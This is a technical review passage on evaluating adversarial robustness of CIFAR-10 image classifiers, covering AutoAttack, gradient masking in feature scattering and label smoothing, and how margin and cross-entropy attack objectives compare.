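In *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) re-tested dozens of published defences with AutoAttack, their fixed set of four attacks. Their results for three CIFAR-10 networks include adversarial interpolation training, a successor to feature scattering. "Margin ratio" is the margin divided by another difference between logits, which makes the attack insensitive to the scale of the logits.

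| Test attack | PGD training | Feature scattering | Adversarial interpolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean images) | 87.14 | 89.98 | 90.25 |
| Cross-entropy, untargeted | 44.75 | 64.42 | 71.40 |
| Random search, no gradients | 53.10 | 59.12 | 66.88 |
| Margin ratio, untargeted | 46.03 | 48.96 | 49.40 |
| Nearest boundary, targeted | 44.75 | 38.48 | 38.99 |
| Margin ratio, targeted | 44.28 | 37.29 | 37.54 |
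| AutoAttack (worst of its four attacks) | 44.04 | 36.64 | 36.45 |

The targeted margin-ratio attack, which runs a separate search for each of the nine wrong classes, caused most of the drop in accuracy. Compared with the untargeted version, it lowered accuracy by less than 2 points for the PGD-trained network and by nearly 12 points for the feature-scattering network. The combined result for feature scattering was 24 points below the 60.6% that Zhang and Wang had reported.

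The random search also reveals the gradient masking, because it was stronger than the cross-entropy attack against feature scattering even though it doesn't use gradients. Against the PGD-trained network, it was much weaker than the cross-entropy attack, as expected.

*RayS* (2020) confirmed the reversal with an attack that uses only the network's predicted class to search for the direction in which the decision boundary is closest. On 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, the attack left the feature-scattering network with 44.5% accuracy, compared with 54.0% for PGD training and 57.3% for TRADES. These figures are slightly higher than the accuracy under ordinary PGD for PGD training and TRADES, but 26 points lower for feature scattering.

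The same experiments show that the test attack's objective mattered more than its access to the network:

| Test attack | Objective | PGD training | Feature scattering |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 100 steps | Cross-entropy | 50.6 | 70.4 |
| SignHunter (no gradients) | Cross-entropy | 50.9 | 67.3 |
| PGD, 100 steps | Margin | 51.5 | 54.8 |
| Square (no gradients) | Margin | 52.7 | 55.3 |

On the PGD-trained network, all four attacks give results within about 2 points of each other. On feature scattering, the results depend on the attack's objective, and the two margin attacks give very similar results although only one uses gradients. *RayS* attributes this to the weakness seen in the three-class example, which is that cross-entropy doesn't measure how close the strongest wrong class is to overtaking the correct one.

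### Why the margin attack also fell short

Attacks using the margin loss also missed some errors. *Imbalanced Gradients* attributes this to the loss having two parts, since maximizing the margin means raising the highest wrong logit and lowering the true one. The gradients of the two parts can point in opposite directions for a given colour value. The larger gradient then decides the sign of the step, even if following the smaller one would lead to the error.

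Suppose the input is a single number that starts at 0, and the attack can move it by up to 2 in either direction. As the input moves right, the true logit falls steeply, but the wrong logit falls too and is still below it at +2. As the input moves left, the wrong logit rises, and the prediction has changed by the time the input reaches −2. The gradient of the margin at 0 points right because the true logit changes faster there than the wrong logit, so the attack ends at +2 and fails.

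PGD that maximized only the highest wrong logit fooled the feature-scattering network more often than PGD on the full margin, even though that logit is only one of the margin's two terms. On a PGD-trained network, the full margin worked better. Margin Decomposition, the attack that *Imbalanced Gradients* introduces, exploits this difference by spending its first 20 steps on one term and the remaining 80 on the full margin, switching terms at each restart. It left the feature-scattering network with 42.16% accuracy, compared with 69.35% under PGD. Running the attack separately for every wrong class reduced accuracy to 36.72%, close to the AutoAttack result.

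The usual checks for gradient masking had not revealed the problem. Iterative attacks beat one-step attacks, unlimited perturbations always succeeded, and 100,000 random perturbations per image found no errors that PGD had missed. Changing the attack's objective helped far more than searching longer. Restarting PGD 100 times with 400 steps each lowered accuracy only from 68.64% to 64.10%. An attack that estimates gradients from the network's outputs succeeded on 28.2% of images with its usual objective, but on 45.6% with the two-stage objective.

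Testers attacked the network that Zhang and Wang had released, so there was no dispute over whether they had tested the right model, as there had been with the logit pairing results. Results still varied with the settings. *Imbalanced Gradients* reports 69.56% accuracy under a 100-step margin attack, 9 points higher than Zhang and Wang's own figure for that kind of attack.

### Label smoothing as apparent robustness

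*Imbalanced Gradients* identifies label smoothing as one likely cause. In its experiments, smoothing made networks harder for PGD to attack without making them more robust. Adding smoothing of 0.5, the amount Zhang and Wang used, to ordinary training raised accuracy under PGD from 0% to 10.86%, but accuracy under Margin Decomposition stayed at 0%. Adding it to PGD training raised accuracy under PGD from 45.32% to 51.15%, while accuracy under Margin Decomposition went from 44.70% to 44.54%.

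Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness*, worked out what smoothing does to the logits. Let α be the amount of smoothing, K the number of classes and Mᵢ the gap between the true logit and the logit of wrong class i. The smoothed loss is then

log( 1 + Σ exp(−Mᵢ) ) + (α/K) · Σ Mᵢ

with both sums over the wrong classes. The first term is ordinary cross-entropy, which always rewards wider gaps. The second penalizes them. If all the gaps are equal, the two balance at a gap of log(K/α − K + 1), which for ten classes and α = 0.5 is log 11, or about 2.4. Fu and colleagues' measurements agree with this. At that amount of smoothing, the logits ranged from about −0.3 to 2.2, compared with −5 to 15 without smoothing.

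Smoothing trains all the wrong classes towards the same logit. *Imbalanced Gradients* argues that this flattens their gradients, so the true class dominates the attack's direction. Pushing the wrong classes together matters more than making the logits small, which is not a defence in itself because dividing every logit by the same number changes neither the predictions nor the sign of the margin's gradient.

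Fu and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with α = 0.9 and no adversarial examples at all, and compared it with a PGD-trained one.

| Test attack | Smoothing only | PGD training |
|---|---|---|
| None (clean images) | 94.74 | 86.83 |
| PGD, 10 larger steps | 64.01 | 52.32 |
| PGD, 20 smaller steps | 74.83 | 51.24 |
| Margin, 20 steps | 74.10 | 50.73 |
| MultiTargeted | 25.02 | 50.34 |
| PGD with automatic step size | 6.86 | 49.35 |
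| Output Diversified Initialization | 0.15 | 49.13 |
| PGD computed on an ordinary network | 8.15 | 85.15 |

Under 20-step PGD, the network trained with smoothed labels looks far more robust than the PGD-trained one. Output Diversified Initialization, which pushes the logits in random directions before maximizing the margin, reduces that robustness to almost nothing. Perturbations copied from an ordinary network are nearly as effective, leaving 8% accuracy, so PGD was failing to find harmful perturbations that existed. Fu and colleagues call this robustness "incomplete", which understates the weakness. They still suggest smoothing where a low level of defence is enough, because it takes little compute and preserves clean accuracy, but 8% accuracy hardly provides even that.

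They also doubt that imbalanced gradients are the whole explanation and say they have not found the underlying reason. Their results support that doubt, since switching from cross-entropy to the margin barely helped, while better starting points and larger steps helped greatly, even with cross-entropy as the objective.

Smoothing doesn't fully explain the feature-scattering result either. The automatic-step-size attack on cross-entropy broke the network that relied on smoothing alone, but it left feature scattering at 64.42% accuracy. Pal and colleagues do not mention label smoothing among their training settings, yet their feature-scattering network kept 53.2% accuracy under 40-step PGD and only 32.5% under the margin attack. Their PGD-trained network kept about 75% under both. They suggest that the transport distance pushes examples towards an unspecified class and does not directly widen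 the margin between classes. This fits the two-image example, where changes that leave the predictions correct score higher on the attack's objective.

Their results also suggest that the apparent advantage came from smoothing. In the speaker experiments, feature scattering scored 22 points below PGD training even under plain PGD, whereas on CIFAR-10 it had scored 26 points above, also under plain PGD. This comparison is only suggestive because the data, the network and the number of attack steps all differed. The decisive experiment would be to retrain the CIFAR-10 network without smoothing and test it with AutoAttack, which neither *Imbalanced Gradients* nor Fu and colleagues did.

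### Adversarial interpolation training

Zhang next developed adversarial interpolation training with Xu. It alters both the image and its label, then trains the network on the altered pair. *Imbalanced Gradients* classifies it as another form of label smoothing because it alters the labels. The PyTorch code for "Adversarial Interpolation Training" includes a trained CIFAR-10 network, so other researchers could again test the original.

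The reported robust accuracy was 68.7%, and AutoAttack lowered it to 36.45%, a larger drop than for feature scattering. *RayS* lowered accuracy to 46.9%, compared with 75.3% under 100-step PGD. Margin attacks were less informative here than on feature scattering, since accuracy was still 68.9% after 100 steps.

Targeting every wrong class was not enough to expose the weakness. *Imbalanced Gradients* reports that MultiTargeted, which uses the plain margin and small steps, left 66.30% accuracy, while the targeted margin-ratio attack, which adjusts its own step size, left 37.53%. One example from this network suggests why small steps failed. The margin was flat in the direction that lowers the true class's logit but rose steeply in the opposite direction. The attack could have succeeded by first raising that logit, which neither cross-entropy nor the margin rewards.

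### The robustness that was left

Feature scattering made the network more robust than ordinary training, which leaves 0% accuracy under 20-step PGD. But in Croce and Hein's comparison, its accuracy under AutoAttack is 36.64%, 7.4 points below that of the PGD-trained network, while its clean accuracy is 2.8 points higher. The robustness gap is wider against the 50.80% that Gowal and colleagues measured for PGD training on the same architecture. They also list feature scattering among the defences that stronger attacks have broken.

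Feature scattering's lower training compute does not make up for this. Croce and Hein also tested a network that Wong and colleagues had trained in 2020 with one-step FGSM attacks from random starting points. Those attacks used the true label, which carries the risk of label leaking that Zhang and Wang had wanted to avoid, but the network kept 43.21% accuracy under Croce and Hein's attacks.

The transport distance may still help when added to other objectives. Pal and colleagues built a training attack that maximizes the sum of cross-entropy, the margin and the transport distance. Training with it raised speaker-recognition accuracy to 78.8% under 40-step PGD and 78.5% under the margin attack, about 3 points higher than PGD training. Both test attacks maximize losses that the training attack also included, so the improvement could shrink under more varied attacks.

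## 2020: stronger test attacks re-rank the training methods

Feature scattering was one of many defences whose reported accuracy fell in 2020. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models from recent papers and measured a lower robust accuracy than the original paper for all but one. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models and 30 points for 8. The remaining model's accuracy was 0.03 points higher than reported, and its developers had already tested it using PGD with 180 restarts.

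### How training can defeat a test attack

A network can look robust because it is so overconfident that its cross-entropy gradients round to zero. Multiplying all the logits by a large constant is enough to cause this, without changing any predictions. For example, a CIFAR-10 network by Atzmon and colleagues had a clean accuracy of 81.3%, which fell to 78.9% under PGD on cross-entropy but to about 40% under PGD on the margin loss. When Croce and Hein divided the network's logits by a constant before attacking, PGD on cross-entropy gave a much more accurate estimate of its robustness.

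Gradients can also be large and still lead the attack in the wrong direction. An attack that maximizes one loss then misses errors that an attack on another loss finds, as happened with feature scattering. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) describe a more basic fault, a loss that does not measure the attack's success. They call a loss consistent if higher values always mean a stronger attack. If the loss is inconsistent, even a perfect search for its maximum can end at a correctly classified image, as it does for cross-entropy in the three-class example.

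Training and testing on the same objective is also risky because the weights adapt to the attack later used to test them. In a mild case, the margin-trained network from 2020 led under a margin attack but fell behind under a stronger test. Tramèr and colleagues found a worse case in ME-Net, a defence that masks random pixels and then reconstructs the image. Its developers combined it with adversarial training, but their attack did not average over the random masks. An attack that did so reduced accuracy to 32%, while adversarial training alone gives the same architecture over 40%. The weak attack used in training probably caused this loss of robustness.

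### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein blamed many failed evaluations on PGD's fixed step size and on cross-entropy, and they replaced both. Their version of PGD, called APGD, starts with steps of 2ε, the full width of the allowed range. With a budget of 100 steps, it checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size in either of two cases:

- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
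- The last checkpoint left the step size unchanged, and the best loss has not improved since.

After halving, the search resumes from the best point so far. Each move also includes a quarter of the previous move as momentum.

Their new objective is the margin ratio that they used against feature scattering. Its full name is the difference-of-logits ratio, or DLR:

DLR = ( highest wrong logit − z_y ) / ( z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎ )

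Here z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest of all the logits. The numerator is the margin loss, so DLR is positive exactly when the model is wrong. Multiplying every logit by a positive constant c multiplies the numerator and the denominator by c, which cancels. Adding a constant to every logit changes neither difference. A small example, with the first class as the true one, confirms the first property:

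| | Logits 5, 3, 1 | Logits 500, 300, 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.14 | 0 (after rounding) |
| Margin loss | −2 | −200 |
| DLR | −2/4 = −0.5 | −200/400 = −0.5 |

The denominator also steers the search towards points where one wrong class scores higher than the other wrong classes. In the three-class example from the start, DLR is −1 for the harmless perturbation A and +0.02 for the harmful perturbation B. The lowest value DLR can take on a correctly classified input is −1.

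On 43 models, APGD left an average accuracy of 54.00% with cross-entropy, 49.46% with the margin loss and 48.53% with DLR. The best fixed-step version of PGD left 54.84%, 50.42% and 50.47% with the same three losses. Changing the objective therefore mattered more than adjusting the steps. The margin loss did nearly as well as DLR on average, but on one model it left accuracy 21 points higher.

AutoAttack combines four attacks:

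- APGD maximizes cross-entropy for 100 steps, without a target.
- APGD maximizes a targeted version of DLR for 100 steps towards each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes.
- The fast adaptive boundary attack, FAB, searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction. For each of nine target classes, it uses a linear approximation of the boundary between that class and the true one. It succeeds if the perturbation it finds is within the limit.
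- Square Attack uses no gradients. It tries random changes in square patches of the image, keeps those that help, and stops after 5,000 queries to the model.

The targeted DLR divides z_t − z_y, where t is the target class, by z₍₁₎ − (z₍₃₎ + z₍₄₎)/2. With the original denominator, the ratio would equal −1 whenever the true class ranked first and the target third, so its gradient would be zero.

An image counts as correctly classified only if it withstands all four attacks. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) had already recommended taking the best attack for each image instead of the best attack on average. Two attacks that each fool half the images can together fool all of them.

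The combination matters because each attack fails badly on some model. Cross-entropy APGD left accuracy as much as 89 points higher than the best of the four attacks did on the same model. The largest gap was 70 points for Square Attack, 59 for FAB and just under 12 for targeted DLR.

### One search for each wrong class

The separate searches for nine targets follow an idea from *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (Gowal, Uesato and colleagues, 2019), which introduced the MultiTargeted attack. MultiTargeted runs PGD once for each wrong class t, maximizing z_t − z_y, and keeps any perturbation that causes an error. It later exposed weaknesses in several defences.

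This can succeed where the margin loss fails, although the margin loss also tracks the strongest wrong class. Suppose the input is a single number, the attack can change it by any δ between −1 and 1, and there are two wrong classes. Let their logits minus the true logit be

first wrong class: −0.5 + 0.4δ
second wrong class: −0.8 − δ

The first class never overtakes the true one, since its highest value is −0.1, at δ = 1, but the second does at δ = −1, where its value is +0.2. At δ = 0 the first class has the higher value, so PGD on the margin loss moves toward δ = 1 and fails. From a uniformly random start, it succeeds only 39% of the time. MultiTargeted also runs a search for the second class alone, which reaches δ = −1 from any start.

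Gowal and colleagues proved that MultiTargeted always finds the best perturbation if the model is linear within the allowed region and that region is convex. Each logit difference is then linear, so gradient ascent cannot get stuck at a lower peak. They also drew a million random linear classifiers with three classes and one input value. With two restarts, PGD on the margin loss found 96.2% of the possible errors, and 92.4% when only one wrong class was reachable. Good classifiers have few reachable wrong classes, so the margin attack tends to miss a larger share of the possible errors on them.

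Adversarial training tends to make deep networks closer to linear near the data. With equal numbers of gradient steps, MultiTargeted reduced the TRADES network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 53.07%, compared with 53.70% for carefully tuned PGD. On Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, which is much less linear, ordinary PGD was slightly stronger, reducing accuracy to 88.21%, compared with 88.43% for MultiTargeted.

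### Attacks designed for one defence

AutoAttack uses the same settings for every model. Tramèr and colleagues argued that no fixed procedure can replace an adaptive attack, one designed with full knowledge of a particular defence. They substantially lowered the accuracy of all 13 defences they selected from leading conferences. Developers had already tested nearly all of these defences with their own adaptive attacks, so the problem was how they had designed those attacks.

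They read the paper and code, wrote down possible reasons for a failure, and built the simplest loss that would test them. They then chose a search procedure and revised the loss after each attempt. The final attacks were simpler than the originals and used only known techniques.

Asymmetrical adversarial training uses a separate detector for each class and predicts the class whose detector gives the highest score. The original test attack maximized the highest score among the detectors for the wrong classes. That objective can rise without causing an error, because the attack may raise every detector's score by the same amount. Tramèr and colleagues instead targeted each wrong class in turn, maximizing its detector's score minus the highest score among the other detectors. With the defence set to reject 5% of clean images, this attack lowered accuracy from 55% to 37%, below that of ordinary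 PGD training.

They suspected a related flaw in the training. It trains the wrong detectors to give low scores on attacked images, but it trains the true detector only on clean ones, so nothing teaches the true detector to keep its score high under attack.

### Reported and re-evaluated accuracy

Croce and Hein's results include eight CIFAR-10 networks from seven methods that define or change the training adversary. Two of the methods are new to this report: Ding and colleagues' max-margin training, which is meant to increase each image's distance to the decision boundary, and Kim and Wang's sensible adversarial training, which limits the attack to protect clean accuracy. The perturbation limit is 8/255 (0.031 for TRADES). The fourth column shows APGD on cross-entropy alone.

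| Training method | Clean | Reported | Cross-entropy only | AutoAttack | Reported minus AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard PGD | 87.14 | 47.04 | 44.75 | 44.04 | 3.00 |
| TRADES | 84.92 | 56.43 | 55.28 | 53.08 | 3.35 |
| Max-margin | 84.36 | 47.18 | 50.12 | 41.44 | 5.74 |
| Sensible | 91.51 | 57.23 | 56.64 | 34.22 | 23.01 |
| Feature scattering | 89.98 | 60.6 | 64.42 | 36.64 | 23.96 |
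| Bilateral, first network | 92.80 | 58.6 | 59.09 | 29.35 | 29.25 |
| Adversarial interpolation | 90.25 | 68.7 | 71.40 | 36.45 | 32.25 |
| Bilateral, second network | 92.82 | 66.9 | 69.62 | 26.93 | 39.97 |

Standard PGD training ranks last of the eight by reported accuracy but second under AutoAttack, behind TRADES. The two networks with the highest reported accuracy score 7.6 and 17.1 points lower than PGD training under AutoAttack.

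The last column depends partly on how hard the developers attacked their own model. Ding and colleagues reported a lower accuracy than the cross-entropy attack gives, so their test was stronger than that attack. The gap between the cross-entropy and AutoAttack columns is a fairer comparison, because it uses the same two attacks on every network. That gap is 0.7 points for standard PGD training, 2.2 for TRADES, 8.7 for max-margin training, and between 22 and 43 for the rest.

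Step size separates the same two groups. Croce and Hein also ran ordinary PGD with step sizes of ε/10 and 2ε. A step of 2ε moves every colour value to one end of its allowed range, which they compare to an informed random search.

| Training method | Cross-entropy, small steps | Cross-entropy, large steps | DLR, small steps | DLR, large steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard PGD | 44.93 | 46.46 | 46.49 | 48.13 |
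| TRADES | 55.28 | 56.24 | 54.25 | 55.28 |
| Max-margin | 50.57 | 50.16 | 51.67 | 51.46 |
| Sensible | 59.16 | 51.29 | 52.42 | 48.09 |
| Feature scattering | 67.38 | 57.31 | 55.69 | 46.57 |
| Bilateral, first network | 61.92 | 54.96 | 61.40 | 38.23 |
| Adversarial interpolation | 71.69 | 62.52 | 59.16 | 46.72 |
| Bilateral, second network | 69.63 | 61.03 | 54.84 | 35.15 |

Large steps make the attack slightly weaker against standard PGD training and TRADES, and hardly matter for max-margin training. On the other five networks, they lower accuracy by 4 to 23 points. Since this crude search beats a careful one on those networks, following the gradient closely must make the attack less effective there. Max-margin training is vulnerable to a different change. Aiming DLR at each wrong class instead of using it untargeted lowers its accuracy from 50.26% to 41.74%.

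It is tempting to conclude that departing from cross-entropy on the true label causes masking, but TRADES departs from it too and holds up well. The networks also differ in other ways:

- Four of the five networks with large drops trained on smoothed or otherwise altered labels, which can raise accuracy under PGD without adding robustness.
- Feature scattering trains on one-step attacks. Few steps alone do not explain a large drop, though, since Wong and colleagues' one-step FGSM network fell only from 46.06% to 43.21%.
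- The architectures and training schedules vary. Rice and colleagues' larger network, which used PGD training with early stopping, kept 53.42% under AutoAttack. That is 9 points more than the standard PGD network in the table and slightly more than TRADES.

All five networks do worse than standard PGD training in the table, which is strong evidence against their claimed advantage. The table is poor evidence for ranking the attackers' objectives. TRADES's lead, in particular, could come from something other than its KL attack.

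The five also have the highest clean accuracies, from 90% to 93%, and among them robust accuracy falls steadily as clean accuracy rises. They seem to have gained clean accuracy by losing some robustness, although the usual tests showed gains in both. A network can still combine high clean accuracy with robustness. Carmon and colleagues' network, trained with extra images, reached 89.69% clean accuracy and kept 59.53% under AutoAttack.

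### Checks for a new inner objective

To evaluate a new objective for the training adversary, testers should first run longer attacks on the trained model, adding steps and restarts until accuracy stops falling. They should try very large steps as well as small ones, because PGD can level off at a poor maximum when run at only one step size.

The test should use several losses, including at least one that differs from the training objective, and should target each wrong class separately. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) found that no single loss was reliable on every model. Switching between cross-entropy and DLR within one run lowered accuracy by an average of 1.39 points more than the better of the two alone. A large difference between losses is a warning that the attack may be faulty. Tramèr and colleagues usually saw a gap of a few points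 between cross-entropy and the margin loss, so they investigated when one paper reported success rates of 8.5% and 32%. They traced the gap to a PGD implementation that did not take the sign of the gradient, which made the cross-entropy steps far too small on confident predictions.

Perturbations made on other models can test a network without using its gradients. If they cause more errors than a direct attack, the direct attack is missing errors. The source models should include robust networks trained by a different method, because Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) found in *RobustBench* that perturbations transfer well from one robust network to another. Passing this check is only weak evidence of robustness, as the feature-scattering network showed.

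As a final check, Croce and colleagues added a warning to AutoAttack that appears if Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond the gradient attacks. They added it because of a network by Xiao and colleagues with a discontinuous activation function, which makes its gradients nearly useless. The network's reported accuracy was 52.4%, but AutoAttack reduced it to 18.50%. Running Square Attack 30 times instead of once lowered it to 7.40%.

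A model that does not trigger this warning may still not be robust. On feature scattering, Square Attack beat the cross-entropy attack, but targeted DLR beat both, so the warning did not appear. The warning can also appear for a fairly robust model, so it is a reason to test with stronger attacks, not proof that the model is weak. On Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, Square Attack left 88.56% accuracy, while the best gradient attack in AutoAttack left 90.57%.

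### AutoAttack in 2026

AutoAttack is still the standard test. Croce and colleagues built RobustBench, a public ranking of robust models, around it. *VanillaBench* (2026) calls RobustBench the most widely used standardized benchmark in the field. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes AutoAttack as its standard tool.

The test seems accurate for the models that RobustBench accepts. Adding MultiTargeted lowered the scores of the top three CIFAR-10 entries of 2021 by at most 0.06 points. But RobustBench excludes models with zero gradients, random components or an optimization loop at prediction time, because no standard attack works reliably on them. Several recent disputes concern such models. *Auto-ART* (2026) calls reliable evaluation "contested and evolving", and cites findings that testing a randomized defence only once per image inflates its measured robustness.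 It also cites evidence that TRADES shows gradient masking with some batch sizes, learning rates and weights on its KL term, so a method's good record does not guarantee good results with every choice of settings.

Another objection is that AutoAttack often takes longer than training the model, as Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*. They propose maximizing the highest wrong-class probability minus the true-class probability, and report that an attack using this objective beats other single attacks on leading RobustBench models. Like cross-entropy, however, this objective has almost no gradient when the model is nearly certain of the true class. It suits most robust networks, which Croce and colleagues found to be underconfident, but it would be a poor choice as the only test of a new training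 method.

Croce and Hein offered AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, and that is still the right way to use it for a new inner objective. Its four attacks are public and fixed, so researchers can tune a training method to them, deliberately or not. RobustBench therefore invites adaptive attacks from outsiders and lists both the AutoAttack result and the lowest accuracy anyone has found.

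## From 2018: margin losses inside the training loop

In the most thorough comparison, training against a margin attack made networks less robust than training against an attack on cross-entropy. This is surprising because attacks on the margin loss were stronger on average in Croce and Hein's tests, and a loss that strengthens the test attack should strengthen the training attack too. Papers on a few other methods that use a margin attack report gains, though mostly small ones.

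### How the two gradients differ

PGD uses only the signs of the gradient, so a loss affects the attack only through its gradient's direction. For each wrong class j, let dⱼ be the gradient of zⱼ − z_y with respect to the input. Moving the input along dⱼ raises the logit of class j relative to that of the true class y.

Cross-entropy is log Σ exp(zⱼ) − z_y, with the sum over all classes. Differentiating the logarithm multiplies each class's gradient by its probability, and because the probabilities sum to 1, the result simplifies to

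gradient of cross-entropy = Σ pⱼ · dⱼ

with the sum over the wrong classes only. The margin loss is z_m − z_y, where m is the leading wrong class, so

gradient of the margin loss = d_m

The cross-entropy gradient is therefore a sum of the directions towards all the wrong classes, each weighted by that class's probability, while the margin loss uses only d_m, the direction towards the most likely wrong class. With two classes, the sum has a single term, (1 − p_y) · d_m, which has the same signs as d_m, so PGD takes identical steps on both losses.

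With more than two classes, maximizing the margin loss and maximizing cross-entropy can change a colour value in opposite directions. Suppose the true class has a probability of 0.50, the leading wrong class 0.20 and two others 0.15 each. Raising one colour value increases the leading wrong class's score by one unit, lowers the other two wrong classes' scores by one unit each and leaves the true class's score unchanged. An attack on the margin loss raises that value, because only the leading wrong class counts. Cross-entropy weights each wrong class's change by its probability, which gives 0.20 − 0.15 − 0.15 = −0.10, so an attack on cross-entropy lowers the value.

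Neither loss always gives the stronger attack. In the one-dimensional example that showed why MultiTargeted searches for each class separately, the leading wrong class could never overtake the true one, and PGD on the margin loss succeeded from only 39% of random starts. PGD on cross-entropy succeeded from 72%, because the second wrong class contributes to the gradient even before it becomes the leading one.

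Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *MMA Training*, describe the relation between the two losses through a "soft" margin:

soft margin = log Σ exp(zⱼ) − z_y, summed over the wrong classes only

Cross-entropy equals log(1 + exp(soft margin)), so it rises with the soft margin and their gradients are parallel. An attack on cross-entropy is therefore a margin attack that uses a smooth maximum over the wrong classes instead of the exact one. The soft margin exceeds the true margin by at most log(K − 1), which is 2.2 logit points for ten classes. The two losses can rank two perturbations differently only if the perturbations' true margins differ by less than this amount, as in the three-class example.

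### Rounding errors in cross-entropy

The weights pⱼ in the cross-entropy gradient sum to 1 − p_y, which is tiny when the model is confident in the true class and can round to zero. In the usual 32-bit format, this happens once the true class's logit leads the others by about 17.

In *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025) calculate how large the rounding error in the gradient can be. They rewrite the gradient so that the part the attacker needs most, d_m, appears in one term with the factor 1 − p_y. If the computer rounds this term to zero, its relative error is 100%. Otherwise, the relative error is at most a constant set by the number format (2⁻²³ for 32 bits) divided by the size of the term, so smaller terms can have larger relative errors.

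To fix this, they multiply all the logits by a factor c before computing cross-entropy. The coefficient of d_m becomes c · (1 − p_y), with p_y recomputed from the scaled logits. A larger c also makes the model more confident, which shrinks 1 − p_y. With two classes, the product is largest when the scaled logits are about 1.28 apart. An earlier version of the loss always scaled the gap between the top two logits to 1, but the 2025 version recalculates the best value at every step.

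The clearest case is the overconfident CIFAR-10 network by Atzmon and colleagues, on which the margin loss is far stronger than plain cross-entropy. Rescaled cross-entropy reduced the network's accuracy to 40.12%, almost the same as the margin loss did, so the margin loss's advantage over plain cross-entropy there came from the scale of the logits.

Rescaling also lowered accuracy by 0.6 to 3.2 points on the other 14 CIFAR-10 networks that Yu and colleagues tested at 8/255. Rounding is a less convincing explanation for these drops, because adversarially trained networks tend to be underconfident. Rescaling also changes the weights pⱼ. As an attack nears the decision boundary, the gap between the top two logits shrinks and the multiplier grows, so the leading wrong class takes almost all the weight and the gradient becomes that of the margin loss. The comparison does not separate this effect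 from rounding.

The plain margin loss was a stronger test than plain cross-entropy on 12 of the 15 networks and slightly weaker on the other three. It was also slightly weaker on each of five MNIST networks.

### A margin between probabilities

Xie and colleagues proposed the loss p_m − p_y in 2024 for large-scale testing, and it falls between the other two. They show that its gradient is a weighted sum of two cross-entropy gradients, one pushing away from the true class with weight p_y and one pulling towards the leading wrong class with weight p_m. The table below compares the three losses in terms of the directions dⱼ, and its last column applies them to the colour value in the four-class example.

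| Inner loss | Weight on the leading wrong class | Weight on another wrong class j | Gradient in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | p_m | pⱼ | −0.10 |
| Margin | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| Probability margin | p_m · (1 + p_y − p_m) | pⱼ · (p_y − p_m) | +0.17 |

When the model is confident, p_y − p_m is close to 1, and the probability margin behaves like cross-entropy with double the weight on class m. At the decision boundary, p_y equals p_m, so only the d_m term remains. An attack on this loss therefore follows several classes at first and gradually settles on one. The difference-of-logits ratio from AutoAttack also involves a third class, but only in its denominator.

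The loss had already appeared in 2020, as part of a test attack in *Guided Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses* by Sriramanan, Addepalli and colleagues, although Xie and colleagues call it novel. Sriramanan and colleagues found that a margin between probabilities produced stronger attacks on the TRADES network than a margin between logits.

### Max-margin training

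Ding and colleagues' max-margin training uses the word "margin" for something else, the distance from an input to the decision boundary. This distance d is the length of the shortest perturbation that causes an error. Standard adversarial training fixes one limit ε for every image, although some images lie much closer to a boundary than others. Ding and colleagues instead increase each image's own distance, by minimizing the sum of two terms:

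- for each correctly classified image, max(0, d_max − d), which is zero once the distance reaches a chosen ceiling d_max
- for each misclassified image, an ordinary classification loss, multiplied by a constant

The distance d is hard to increase directly because the weights affect it only by moving the boundary. Their main theorem shows that if δ* is the shortest successful perturbation, a small enough gradient step that lowers the margin loss at x + δ* increases d. The margin loss is zero at x + δ* because that point lies on the boundary. Lowering the loss makes it negative there, so the model classifies the point correctly and the boundary moves further out. For example, suppose the margin loss along a line is 2δ − 8, which puts the boundary at δ = 4. If an update lowers the loss by 1 everywhere on the line, the boundary moves to δ = 4.5. The full result assumes, among other things, that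 δ* is unique.

A second theorem shows what standard adversarial training with the margin loss does to the distance. The result depends on how ε compares with d:

- If ε equals d, lowering the worst-case loss increases d itself.
- If ε is smaller than d, it increases a lower bound on d.
- If ε is larger than d, it increases only an upper bound, so d may shrink.

The third case arises because the attack at ε lands well beyond the boundary, so an update can lower the loss there while moving the boundary towards the image.

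In practice, the method searches for perturbations with the soft margin instead of the exact margin loss, and updates the weights with cross-entropy. Ding and colleagues found the exact loss's gradient unstable because it jumps whenever a different wrong class has the highest logit. They also disliked that the exact loss ignores the other logits. For each image, PGD first finds a perturbation of the length that the image needed last time. A bisection search then lengthens or shortens it until the soft margin is zero.

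PGD takes the same steps on the soft margin as in an ordinary cross-entropy attack because the two losses have parallel gradients, and only the length of the perturbation differs. The soft margin is zero exactly when p_y is one half, so with ten classes the search can stop while the model still classifies the input correctly. The results of max-margin training are therefore weak evidence about the margin loss as an attacker's objective.

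Ding and colleagues tested their CIFAR-10 networks with 320 PGD attacks per image, including attacks transferred from other networks. The table gives the limits in units of 1/255 and the percentage of images classified correctly under every attack.

| Training | Clean | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, limit 8 | 85.14 | 67.73 | 46.47 | 26.63 | 12.33 |
| PGD, limit 16 | 68.86 | 57.99 | 46.09 | 33.64 | 22.73 |
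| PGD, limit 24 | 10.90 | 10.60 | 10.34 | 10.11 | 10.00 |
| PGD, limit raised slowly to 24 | 58.36 | 49.05 | 41.13 | 32.10 | 23.76 |
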